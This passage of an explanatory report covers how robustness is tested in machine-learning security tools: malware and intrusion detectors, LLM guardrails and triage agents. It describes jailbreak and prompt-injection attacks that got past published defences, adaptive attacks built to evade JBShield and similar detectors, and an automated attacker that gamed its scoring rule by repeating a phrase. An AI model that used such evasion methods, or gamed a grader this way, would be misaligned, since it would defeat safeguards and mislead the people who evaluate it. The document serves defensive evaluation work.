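# The lack of accepted robustness tests for AI security tools, and what it means for trust, regulation and certification

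## What is an automated defence, and what does it mean to test its robustness?

An automated defence is a security tool that uses machine learning to detect, block or respond to attacks without a person approving each decision. Companies and governments use these tools to protect laptops, networks, mail systems and, more recently, AI chatbots. The tool's behaviour comes largely from patterns in example data, not from rules written by engineers. This means it can recognise attacks nobody has catalogued yet, but it can also fail in ways nobody intended, and attackers can search for those failures.

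Robustness is how well a defence keeps working when someone tries to make it fail or when conditions change. Measuring it is hard, and vendors, buyers and public authorities have not agreed on how to do it.

### Detectors, guardrails and agents

Detectors are the oldest kind of automated defence. A malware detector estimates how likely a file is to be malicious, and a network intrusion detector does the same for traffic. If someone downloads an "invoice" that is really ransomware, the detector on the laptop scores the file and quarantines it before it can run. Network detectors are appealing, according to Hoffman's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (2021), because a model can learn what normal activity looks like, so an intruder has to imitate legitimate use in fine detail to stay hidden.

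A guardrail is a filter or model that screens what goes into or comes out of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the guardrail stops the answer. In the system described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a lightweight check on the model's internal activity screens every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a classifier that uses more compute and reads both sides of the conversation. Over a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

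The newest kind is the AI agent, a language model that can look things up and take actions. Security teams are overwhelmed by alerts, most of them harmless, and sorting them is called triage. Microsoft sells a triage agent that starts work when an alert appears, such as an employee's report of a suspicious email. It closes alerts it judges false and leaves the rest open for a human analyst. Other tools act on the machines themselves. Microsoft's Defender can cut a workstation off from the network, a feature that entered preview in May 2026, according to Devicebase's *Automatic attack disruption can now isolate compromised devices from the network* (2026). Microsoft describes a case at the direct-selling company QNET in which Defender isolated a compromised machine 128 seconds after the first detection, before any analyst had acted.

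Some mistakes by these tools are easier to notice than others. If Defender isolates a healthy workstation, its user will complain within minutes, but if an agent closes a real alert, quite possibly nobody will ever look at it again.

### Accuracy, changing conditions and adaptive attackers

Ordinary accuracy is how often a defence is right on data that nobody has shaped to fool it. Most published figures measure this. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded company activity and had AI agents triage 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks. Each of five common agent designs missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. These poor results measure ordinary accuracy, because the attacker in the recording did not know the agents existed and could not react to them.

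Conditions also change even without an attacker. Staff install new software, the company moves to a new mail provider, and analysts revise their view of what counts as serious. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance concept drift. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, tuned a triage agent on alerts from a large company's security centre until it caught every real threat in the tuning data, then ran it on alerts from a later period. It still caught every threat in three of four scenarios, but in the fourth its detection rate, the share of real threats it flagged, was 0.807. The samples were small (one of the later sets held five real threats among 150 alerts), so the perfect scores deserve some caution too.

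An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack accordingly. Evasion is when such an attacker alters a malicious input so that the defence treats it as harmless, but it still does its damage. Hoffman gives the example of a malware classifier that spots 99% of malware but fails completely against a clever deception. This can happen because the 99% comes from malware that wasn't designed to beat that classifier. Hoffman adds that hardening a model against deception often makes it less accurate on everything else, so if a test reports only robustness or only accuracy, a vendor can score better by sacrificing the other.

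Official documents use "robustness" in different senses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the word to mean withstanding attacks. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an overview from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, uses it to mean maintaining performance under varying circumstances. A vendor could truthfully call a product robust in the ISO/IEC sense without ever testing it against attacks. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. If they are right, a claim that a detector is robust is incomplete unless it specifies against what and in which respect.

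### Why most alarms can be false

A second difficulty affects every detector, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Attacks are rare, and rarity changes what an alarm means.

Take a network that produces a million events a day, ten of them attacks. The detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate, the share of harmless events it wrongly flags, of 0.1%. Then:

- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about ten a day
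- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 a day
- share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Although both rates look excellent, an analyst would have to open about a hundred alerts to find one attack. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that, but cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, would make about half the alerts real.

The argument goes back to Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site that logged a million records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of around one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, the share fell to about 2%, and he thought people would then stop reacting to alarms. *Base-Rate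 Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, though a rare few reached one in a thousand.

The same arithmetic makes a loss of robustness hard to see in daily use. Suppose an attacker learns to evade the detector in the example, and its detection rate falls from 99% to 10%. The daily number of alarms would drop only from roughly 1,010 to roughly 1,001, and nobody watching the queue would notice. Operators can learn about false alarms from daily experience, but they mostly need a test to discover a loss of detection under attack.

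Which percentage a vendor quotes also matters. Microsoft states that Defender isolates a device only above a confidence threshold "maintained at 99% precision". Precision is the share of alarms, here isolations, that are correct. High precision is sensible for a tool that takes machines offline, and Defender achieves it partly by combining many signals before it acts instead of judging single events. But a tool could have 99% precision while acting on only one attack in ten.

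### What an evaluation protocol has to fix

An evaluation protocol is a written procedure that specifies a test in enough detail for two laboratories to get comparable results. *Securing AI-based Security Systems* (Scott-Hayward, 2022) lists agreed datasets, threat models, evaluation techniques and metrics as the necessary parts. A protocol for a security product needs a few more. The entries below are invented examples for a network intrusion detector that show how specific each part has to be.

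| Element | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker wants to move data out of the network, can see whether traffic gets through, and has no copy of the model |
| Attacks and effort | A named set of published attacks, plus a team free to adapt; 1,000 tries per attack, ten working days |
| Data | Thirty days of traffic from three organisations, all later than the detector's training data |
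| Operating threshold | The setting the vendor ships, frozen before the test |
| Metrics | Detection rate, false-positive rate and attack success rate, all at that setting |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 90% of attacks detected after adaptation, with at most one false alarm per 100,000 events |
| Retesting | Every six months and after each model update |

The threat model describes what the attacker knows, wants and can do. What the attacker knows is usually the contentious part. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) recommend assuming, where possible, that the attacker knows the whole system, following the old principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) summarises 2019 guidance that recommends testing both with and without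 that knowledge. Arp and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate.

A robustness test should state the attacker's effort as well as the attacks, because an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the defence, means little without the number of tries. A defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 will probably fail against an attacker who can make a thousand. A study that runs a fixed attack against a fixed defence also cannot support a claim about an attacker who adapts. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) sets out this rule for a different sort of AI, models that predict how an environment will change, but it applies here too. The quality of the attack software matters as well, since a weak implementation of an attack makes the defence look strong. AttackBench, the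 procedure in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), ranks implementations by how well they expose a model's worst case.

Data can produce misleading results even when nobody cheats. Arp and colleagues trained an Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets, and it detected 96% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, the figure fell to 85%. The model had used the address of Google's store as one of the strongest signs that an app was harmless, so it had partly learned to identify the store an app came from. In the alert set that Tsegai and colleagues used, 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from two kinds of website scanning and only two from an attempt to gain higher privileges, so a good score on it is very weak evidence of performance on the later stages of a break-in.

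Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a set value, called the operating threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events, and a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. A vendor who picks the threshold after seeing the test data can therefore pick one that makes the product look good. For the same reason, *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) requires the false alarm and detection rates to come from the same detector, decision rule and data. Guardrails also need to be tested on both harmful and harmless inputs. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports two guardrails that each gave the same verdict on 300 image inputs, which ranged from plainly harmful to plainly innocent. The guardrails could read only text, and the test software had dropped the images before they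 ran. A block rate on harmful inputs alone could not have distinguished that failure from ordinary misclassification.

The acceptance criterion is the result a product must reach to pass. Chen and colleagues set a strict criterion for their agent, a detection rate of 1.0 on the tuning data. If it falls short, the alerts go back to human analysts. Such a clear criterion is easier to set inside one company. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend any tolerable level of risk because, they say, it depends too much on the application. That is reasonable for a taxonomy, but a laboratory needs a specified level before it can pass or fail a product.

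Retesting is on the list because the product, the network and the attackers all change. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) calls it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically once a system is in use.

### Benchmarks, standards and certificates

Benchmarks, protocols, standards and certificates are different things, though people often treat them as interchangeable. A benchmark is a fixed task with fixed data and scoring, such as the 1,247 alerts above. It lets researchers compare systems, but it need not include an attacker or a pass mark. A protocol also specifies the remaining items in the table.

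A standard is a document that a recognised body has agreed and published, but standards vary a great deal in what they contain. The 2021 ISO/IEC overview describes methods of assessing robustness and sets no requirements. The 2025 document sets requirements for planning, running and documenting tests. It has testers choose tests according to the risks they identify, so two laboratories could follow it faithfully and attack the same product in quite different ways.

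A certificate is a formal statement by an independent body that a product met stated requirements, so its value depends on what those requirements are. ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms that specified requirements have been fulfilled, from validation, which confirms that the requirements for a particular intended use have been fulfilled. A certificate can be sound as verification but of little use to a hospital whose network is very different from the one used in the test.

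"Certified" has a second meaning, which causes confusion in this field. In machine-learning research, certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated limit alters a model's output. An ISO/IEC draft uses a related term, "stability", for output that stays the same under specified changes to the input. The mathematical guarantee doesn't require the involvement of any authority, and it doesn't cover changes beyond the limit. A vendor's model can therefore have either the guarantee or an official certificate without the other. Some researchers use "certify" more loosely. *Evaluating the Evaluators* examines how far to trust the tests "used to certify adversarial robustness", by which it means ordinary experiments with attacks.

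An accepted protocol is one that vendors, buyers, laboratories and regulators all treat as settling the question it tests. Technical quality alone does not make a protocol accepted. Even an excellent protocol is of little help to a buyer if only its inventors use it, because reports from two vendors may be incompatible and give the buyer no way to choose between them. In 2022, Scott-Hayward pointed to RobustBench, a shared benchmark with strong standardised attacks, as a model to follow. However, RobustBench covers image classification, and she judged that security systems needed more research before they could have an equivalent.

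### Who needs the evidence, and for what

The organisation that runs the tool, known as the operator, decides how much authority to give it. For example, Microsoft lets administrators choose whether Defender's remediation waits for approval, and recommends full automation. To choose well, an operator needs error rates measured under conditions like its own, and some idea of how much harm a wrong isolation or a wrongly closed alert would do. A general pass mark helps only a little, because a bank and a small school will weigh those errors differently.

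A regulator has to decide whether a maker or operator has met a legal duty, usually for many products and without access to the networks where they run, so comparable results matter more to it than local detail. Scott-Hayward proposes that nobody should accept an AI-based security system unless its supplier can at least show that it has been evaluated against adversarial attacks. This is a reasonable minimum, but evidence of an evaluation doesn't show that the product did well in it. A regulator that wants evidence of good performance needs an acceptance criterion.

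The certifier decides whether to endorse a statement that others will rely on. It needs the requirements and the pass mark before testing starts, a procedure that a second laboratory could repeat, and a rule for what happens to the certificate when the vendor releases a new model.

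## How much does a defence's measured robustness depend on the test?

A defence's measured robustness depends a great deal on the test. The same defence can stop nearly everything in one test and almost nothing in another. The difference may come from the attack, the data, the threshold or just how the testers counted. The clearest evidence concerns language models, because researchers have retested published defences with a stronger attacker.

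### Twelve language-model defences, tested again

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce something its maker forbids, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or other material that the model reads while working for someone else, to make the model do what the outsider wants.

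Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences against these attacks. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but in the retest most had rates above 90%. For example, the rate for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, was 2% in its developers' tests and 96% in the retest. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases.

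The old and new tests differed mainly in what the attacker could do. Developers had usually run a fixed list of attack texts that had worked on earlier models, or generic attack software with a small computing budget. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence and let it improve through trial and error. In their search attack, a language model proposed a text, saw how the protected system responded and tried again, up to 800 times. They ran it on simulated office tasks from a benchmark called AgentDojo, with these results for two of the models they protected:

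| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | Median tries to first success (Gemini) | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% |
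| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini results are the most troubling because the fixed attack never succeeded against any of the seven defences or against the unprotected model. A vendor could have attached any of these products to GPT-5 Mini, run the standard test and truthfully reported that no attack succeeded, even if the product did nothing.

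The median number of tries shows that most successes took few attempts, but it excludes the scenarios in which the search failed. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several parallel searches, would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

PIGuard, a guardrail that screens text for injected instructions, looks like the best of the seven on Gemini. But with PIGuard in place, the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its harmless tasks, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its modest resistance if it were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

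### What the human contest added

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed attack texts into a web page, watched what the agent did and tried again. Together they beat every challenge, without being told whether a defence was in place.

The contestants and the search attack attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The contestants as a group succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of perhaps several hundred people broke it, while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

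The contest also shows that measured robustness depends on whether you count scenarios or attempts. When Spotlighting protected GPT-5 Mini, attackers broke every scenario, but fewer than 1% of their submissions succeeded. The first result matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the second if a few failed attempts will get the attacker blocked.

These results are strong evidence that the original tests were misleading, but weaker evidence about which defence is best. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the rates because they used different attacks and benchmarks for different defences. They also left out defences in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted material. Their attack would have failed against such defences in most of the chosen scenarios, although these defences suit only a limited range of tasks.

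### JBShield and its replacement

Requiring developers to test against an adaptive attacker does not guarantee a reliable result. JBShield's developers ran such a test, and their result didn't hold up.

JBShield checks a language model's internal activity for two signals as the model processes a prompt, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks. It flags the prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported that an attack modified to weaken one signal and strengthen the other succeeded 0% of the time on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found no detailed description of that attack and no public code for it, so they designed their own.

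Derya and Sunar needed three attempts. The first attack targeted only the model's tendency to refuse, and succeeded between 1% and about 6% of the time. The second targeted only the detector and reached 50% at best. The third combined both aims and reached 53.4%. If they had stopped after the first, they would have more or less confirmed the original result.

The 53.4% success rate covers only the 88 of 100 harmful requests for which the attack produced a candidate prompt. Out of all 100, it succeeded on 47, which is still far from zero. The attack also kept working when Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different amounts of example data, with success rates from 43.6% to 64.1%.

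They then built a replacement, called RTV, which takes readings at several points inside the model and flags any prompt whose pattern of readings is unlike those of both ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts. RTV caught all 164 of the prompts they had made to attack JBShield. This alone is weak evidence of robustness, because they designed RTV after studying those prompts. So they also wrote two new attacks using full knowledge of RTV, including its threshold. The better one succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

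This is much better practice than testing a new defence only on old attacks. But the people who wrote the attacks also wanted the defence to work, and a second team can find weaknesses they missed, as happened with JBShield.

The sample is also small, at 100 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Derya and Sunar tested only Llama-3-8B. They left for later work tests against a more powerful attacker who can manipulate the model's numerical inputs directly, a method that has beaten related detectors.

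JBShield did better than RTV, however, against two standard jailbreak methods. Against PAIR, which produces natural-sounding prompts, JBShield caught 77% and RTV 58%. Against AutoDAN, JBShield caught 97% and RTV 72%. JBShield had the advantage of seeing examples of each attack type beforehand, which RTV doesn't need. A buyer who looked only at the standard attacks might still choose JBShield, but would choose RTV after looking only at the adaptive attacks.

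Measured robustness also depends on the detection threshold. RTV caught all 164 JBShield attack prompts at a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of legitimate prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 133 of the attacks, or 81%. Since harmless prompts far outnumber attacks on most services, 81% is probably closer to what an operator would get.

### Malware detectors

The problem is older for malware detectors. In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, reported that one fixed change got nearly 90% of a sample of 384 malicious files past the detector from Cylance, an early seller of antivirus software built on machine learning. The researchers found the weakness by studying that product, and a general collection of attacks would probably have missed it.

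A more recent study shows how far the result can depend on the attacker even when the detector, the files and the threshold stay the same. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested AdvDA, a detector that its operators retrain every month to keep up with new malware. They used two attackers:

- The first knows everything about the model and alters the numbers that the model computes from a file. This attacker succeeded 100% of the time.
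- The second sees only the detector's score and alters the program itself, in ways that keep it working. This attacker, using a published method called MalGuise, succeeded about 13% of the time.

Neither figure shows how robust AdvDA is. The first attacker never has to produce a program that runs, so 100% may overstate what an attacker could achieve in practice. The 13% may understate it, because MalGuise is a capable attack that is poorly suited to AdvDA. It beat a different detector more than 90% of the time on the same files. Li and colleagues think it does worse against AdvDA because AdvDA converts each file into an image, where small local changes get lost. An attack designed around that conversion might do considerably better.

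They then trained several versions of AdvDA on examples of one attack or the other. Each kind of training helped only against its own attack. The versions trained on MalGuise examples still failed 100% of the time against the first attacker. Larger attacks of the same kind could also undo the benefit. One version let through 3.2% of attacks of the size it had trained on, but 75.9% of attacks four times as large.

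### Why the malware study compares only shared detections

Attack success rates are hard to compare fairly across these versions. The rate normally counts only malware that the detector caught before the attack, since a file that already evades detection doesn't need disguising. Different detectors catch different files, so their rates are measured on different sets of malware, which can make a poor detector look robust.

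Suppose two hypothetical detectors scan the same 100 malicious files. Detector A catches 80 of them, and the attacker then gets 20 of those 80 past it, a success rate of 25%. Detector B catches only the 30 most blatant files, and the attacker gets 3 of those past it, a rate of 10%. B seems more robust by this measure, but after the attack A still catches 60 files and B only 27.

Li and colleagues set each version's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on the same harmless files, so that no version can score better just by flagging more files. They then attack only the malware that all nine versions detect at that rate, so every attack success rate has the same denominator.

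With this method, the weakest version largely determines which files remain, and at the strictest setting only 54 remained in one month. The remaining files are also the easiest malware to recognise, so attackers might do better on borderline files.

A robustness score also can't replace the ordinary detection rate. The version with the lowest MalGuise success rate, 3.2%, detected only 31% of ordinary malware, compared with 70% for the version with no added protection. Another version, which cut the success rate to 5.1% and kept the detection rate at 70%, is clearly the better choice.

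Changing only the allowed false-positive rate had a large effect on the results. For one version under the first attack, the average success rate was 40% when the threshold allowed 0.5% false positives, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. Part of this drop occurs because the set of shared files also changes with the threshold. Still, a vendor free to choose the threshold could more than halve the reported success rate.

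### Network intrusion detectors

Two comparisons from 2026 reach striking conclusions about network intrusion detectors, and both need careful reading.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on 1.2 million records of traffic from internet-connected devices. The models were a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. The random forest was the most accurate on clean data, at 99.98%, but under the smallest attack its accuracy fell to 26.8%, while the CNN's was 95.5% and the LSTM's was 85.0%. The study recommends CNNs for real networks.

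The study tested two attacks at three sizes and also considered how changes in ordinary traffic affected the models. The CNN did better than both other models only at the smallest attack size, where the stronger attack reduced it to 85.4% and the LSTM to 68.6%. The LSTM was slightly ahead at the two larger sizes, and all three models ended up between 28% and 30% when the stronger attack was ten times larger. The attacks on the two neural networks used full knowledge of each model, but the forest faced only attacks designed for the CNN. The study's CNN consists of fully connected layers, despite its name, so the result is weak evidence about convolutional networks in general.

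*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) was broader, covering fifteen models, eight attacks and three defence strategies on 6.3 million traffic records. Alatawi designed every attack against one neural network, then replayed the resulting traffic against the other models. On average, the share of malicious traffic that the models detected fell from 87% to 67%.

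Here the ranking of the defences depends on the attack. A group of ordinary models voting together let through 98% of PGD attacks but only 9% of CW∞ attacks. Models trained on examples of attacks let through 5% of PGD attacks and 39% of CW∞ attacks. Someone who tested with only one of these attacks would therefore favour the defence that does worse against the other.

Alatawi's own defence combines the two approaches, and attacks succeeded against it only 3% of the time on average. But she trained it on more than 800,000 examples of the same eight attacks she used to test it, so the result shows that it recognises those attacks, not how well it would handle others. The size of the improvement is also unclear, because the paper gives the average success rate against undefended models as 41% in one place and 56% in another.

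Her study also shows that combining several results into one score can mislead. Her Robustness Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines two measures of accuracy with the attack success rate. The voting models averaged 0.74 on this index, better than the undefended average of 0.68, even though attacks got past them more than half the time.

Both studies changed the numbers that summarise a connection, such as its duration and packet counts, rather than sending altered traffic over a network. Some combinations of those numbers may not correspond to any possible connection, and Raj and colleagues concede that their attacks would produce broken packets. The figures therefore measure the models' sensitivity to small changes, which is useful to know but which an intruder might not be able to exploit.

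### Flaws in the data, and training on the future

Researchers usually build public traffic datasets by staging attacks on a test network and recording the traffic. This gives them reliable labels, but it also leaves clues in the data that real attacks wouldn't.

Time is one such clue. If the researchers stage a flood of traffic on Tuesday afternoon and a password attack on Wednesday morning, a model can score well by learning the schedule. Raj and colleagues included the timestamp and an identifier for each connection among the 30 features their models used. They attribute the forest's collapse to the abrupt way decision trees divide the data. Another possible cause is that the forest relied on the timestamp and the attack changed it slightly. Repeating the test without those two features would help to distinguish between the explanations.

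This is the same kind of mistake as when the Android detector learned to recognise an app store. Merged datasets carry a similar risk. Alatawi used a collection of several older datasets, and if one source network contributed most of the examples of some attack, a model might learn to recognise the network instead of the attack.

Rare attacks cause a different problem. The test set that Raj and colleagues used had 246,283 records, but only one was of ARP spoofing, in which an intruder impersonates another device on a local network. One record is too few to measure how well a model detects that attack, and missing it would hardly change the model's overall accuracy.

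A detector's score also depends on whether the test records are from a later period than the training records. A detector installed in June can learn only from what happened before June. If researchers shuffle records from the whole year and pick the test set at random, the model trains on some attacks from December and is tested on attacks from March, so its score will usually be too high. Shuffling can also split a single attack between the two sets. The data in the Raj study include about 441,000 records of port scans, and a random fifth of them went into the test set. Many of those probably came from the same scans as the training records, so the model only had to recognise more records from scans it had trained on.

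Both intrusion studies split their data at random, keeping the proportions of each class the same. Neither split respects time.

Li and colleagues' malware study does this better, training on one month and testing on the next. Between 27% and 50% of the malware families in each month had not appeared the month before, and the unprotected detector caught about 70% of malware. Malware detection is a different task from intrusion detection, so the gap between 70% and 99.98% doesn't directly measure the error, but it does suggest why near-perfect scores on shuffled data deserve suspicion. The study still had to treat harmless files as unchanging, because they carried no dates.

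### Errors in the attack software

A test can also go wrong because the attack software is faulty. The AttackBench project compared 102 attacks on nine image-recognition models, giving each attack the same computing budget. It scored them by how close they came to the best result any of them achieved. *Evaluating the Evaluators* reports that one well-known attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, ART. The difference came from details a user might never check, such as how many times the attack restarts. Some other implementations crashed under certain conditions.

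Alatawi generated all eight of her attacks with ART, so AttackBench's result means that a low success rate in her study could reflect either a good defence or a poor implementation of the attack. The result doesn't show that her figures are wrong, because it concerns a different attack and images instead of traffic.

Such errors have been widespread. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein built a standard set of four attacks in 2020 and ran it on more than 50 defended image models. In all but one case, they found lower robustness than the developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

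Automated scoring can also overstate an attack's success. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their automated attackers had learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited the scoring rule without showing any weakness in the defence. They therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Why nobody can freeze an adaptive attack into a script

One solution would be to collect the best attacks in a fixed software package that every laboratory runs. Croce and Hein's set of attacks shows that this is worth doing, because it catches weak defences with little effort and two laboratories using it will get nearly the same result.

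An adaptive attack exploits the way a particular defence works. The attack that beat JBShield 53% of the time succeeded 0% of the time against RTV. If a standards body had adopted that attack as its official test, RTV would have earned a perfect score, although Derya and Sunar could beat it 7% of the time once they redesigned the attack. Knowing the design also helped against MELON, one of the twelve retested defences, which relies on a hidden check. On one model, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without information about the check and 95% of the time with information about how it worked.

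Publishing a fixed test also lets developers train on it, deliberately or not, so a good score may show only that they had access to the test. The intrusion study, for example, used the same eight attacks for training and testing.

The search attack of Nasr and colleagues is software that uses feedback to adapt to each defence. A laboratory could fix the program, the number of tries and the information the attacker receives, and let the attack texts vary. This would be far better than a fixed list of attack texts. However, the search succeeded in only 69% of the scenarios that people broke, and its results varied a lot from run to run. It can show that a defence is weak, but if it fails, a more inventive attacker may still succeed.

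AI agents might eventually do the inventive part as well. Talluri cites a 2025 study by Carlini and colleagues in which the best agent broke 75% of defences written as tidy exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. That gap may well have narrowed, because the study used models from early 2025 and agents have since become much better at long software tasks. But even a very good agent would be hard to build a standard test around, because its results would change whenever its developer released a new version.

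For now, a protocol can specify the attacker's knowledge, time, budget and number of tries, and require a full account of what the attackers attempted, but specifying the attack itself would make the test much less informative. Two competent teams may therefore follow the same protocol and get different results, as the individual contestants did.

### Do real attackers go to this much trouble?

Someone who runs a security team might object that all this is irrelevant because most criminals reuse old tools and move on to an easier target when they fail. If so, a defence that stops common attacks is valuable even if a team of specialists could beat it.

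The objection is right about some of this evidence. Few intruders have a complete copy of the detector they want to evade, and broken packets are useless to an attacker, so the 100% figure for AdvDA and the collapse of the random forest are poor guides to what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to beat. They also accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

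It is much less convincing for language models. Successful searches against most defences on Gemini typically took between 14 and 30 tries and found no completely new strategy. The contestants needed only a web browser. They could watch the agent's steps and learn at once whether they had succeeded, which a real attacker might not be able to do. But an attacker can often get similar feedback by buying the product and practising on it.

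Attackers don't all need to be skilled, because they can reuse weaknesses that others have found. Specialists had to find the weakness in Cylance's detector, but the same change then worked on most of the files they tried, and anyone who obtained it could have used it. Attackers reuse a discovery more often when more organisations run the same product, so a widely used defence needs a harder test than a rare one.

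## Can a mathematical guarantee replace testing?

A mathematical guarantee can replace testing only for narrow claims. When an attack fails in a test, a better one might still succeed. Certified robustness avoids this problem by proving that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. But the limits researchers can prove for security tools are small, and attackers can often exceed them.

### How randomised smoothing works

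Randomised smoothing can give such a guarantee for almost any model. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) works out the largest guarantee the method can give with normally distributed noise, and tests the method on images. A computer represents an image as a long list of numbers. The method adds a little random noise to every number, runs the original classifier on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and takes the most common answer.

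The vote is hard to change because a small deliberate change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. If the classifier answers "cat" for 99% of the copies, a slight shift of the cloud can't reduce that to less than half. The size of shift that the vote is certain to survive is the radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- R is the radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers, and any change smaller than R leaves the answer the same.
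- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- pA is the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, or a lower bound on that probability.
- pB is the probability of the second most common answer, or an upper bound on it.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

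Suppose a detector has two possible answers, the noise has σ = 0.5, and 99% of noisy copies of a file get the answer "malicious". Then pA = 0.99, pB = 0.01 and R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst classifier that would still give 99% of the copies the same answer. When there are only two possible answers, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size d reduces its winning share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. Any other classifier that starts with the same share keeps at least that much. In the example, a change of 0.5 reduces the worst-case share from 99% to about 91%, and a change of 1.16 reduces it to 50%, where the vote can flip.

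Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Classifying an image without a certificate used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

The smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close, and an attacker can cause this deliberately. A security product would need a rule for handling abstentions. If it blocks the file, it will sometimes block harmless software. If it lets the file through, the attacker succeeds without having to get the file classified as harmless.

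Accuracy falls as the certified radius grows. On ImageNet, the best model for a radius of 0.5 classified about 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% of images were both classified correctly and certified at that radius. For the best model at a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. Even a radius of 1 is small, because an attacker could roughly reach that limit by changing 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

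### Why the radius means little for programs and network traffic

Small changes matter for images because people look at them. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of a spam email with a bank's logo. The attacker wants the spam filter to miss the logo but the reader to recognise it, so the logo can't change much. A malicious program only has to run and do its damage, and nobody looks at its bytes, so its author can double its length without losing anything.

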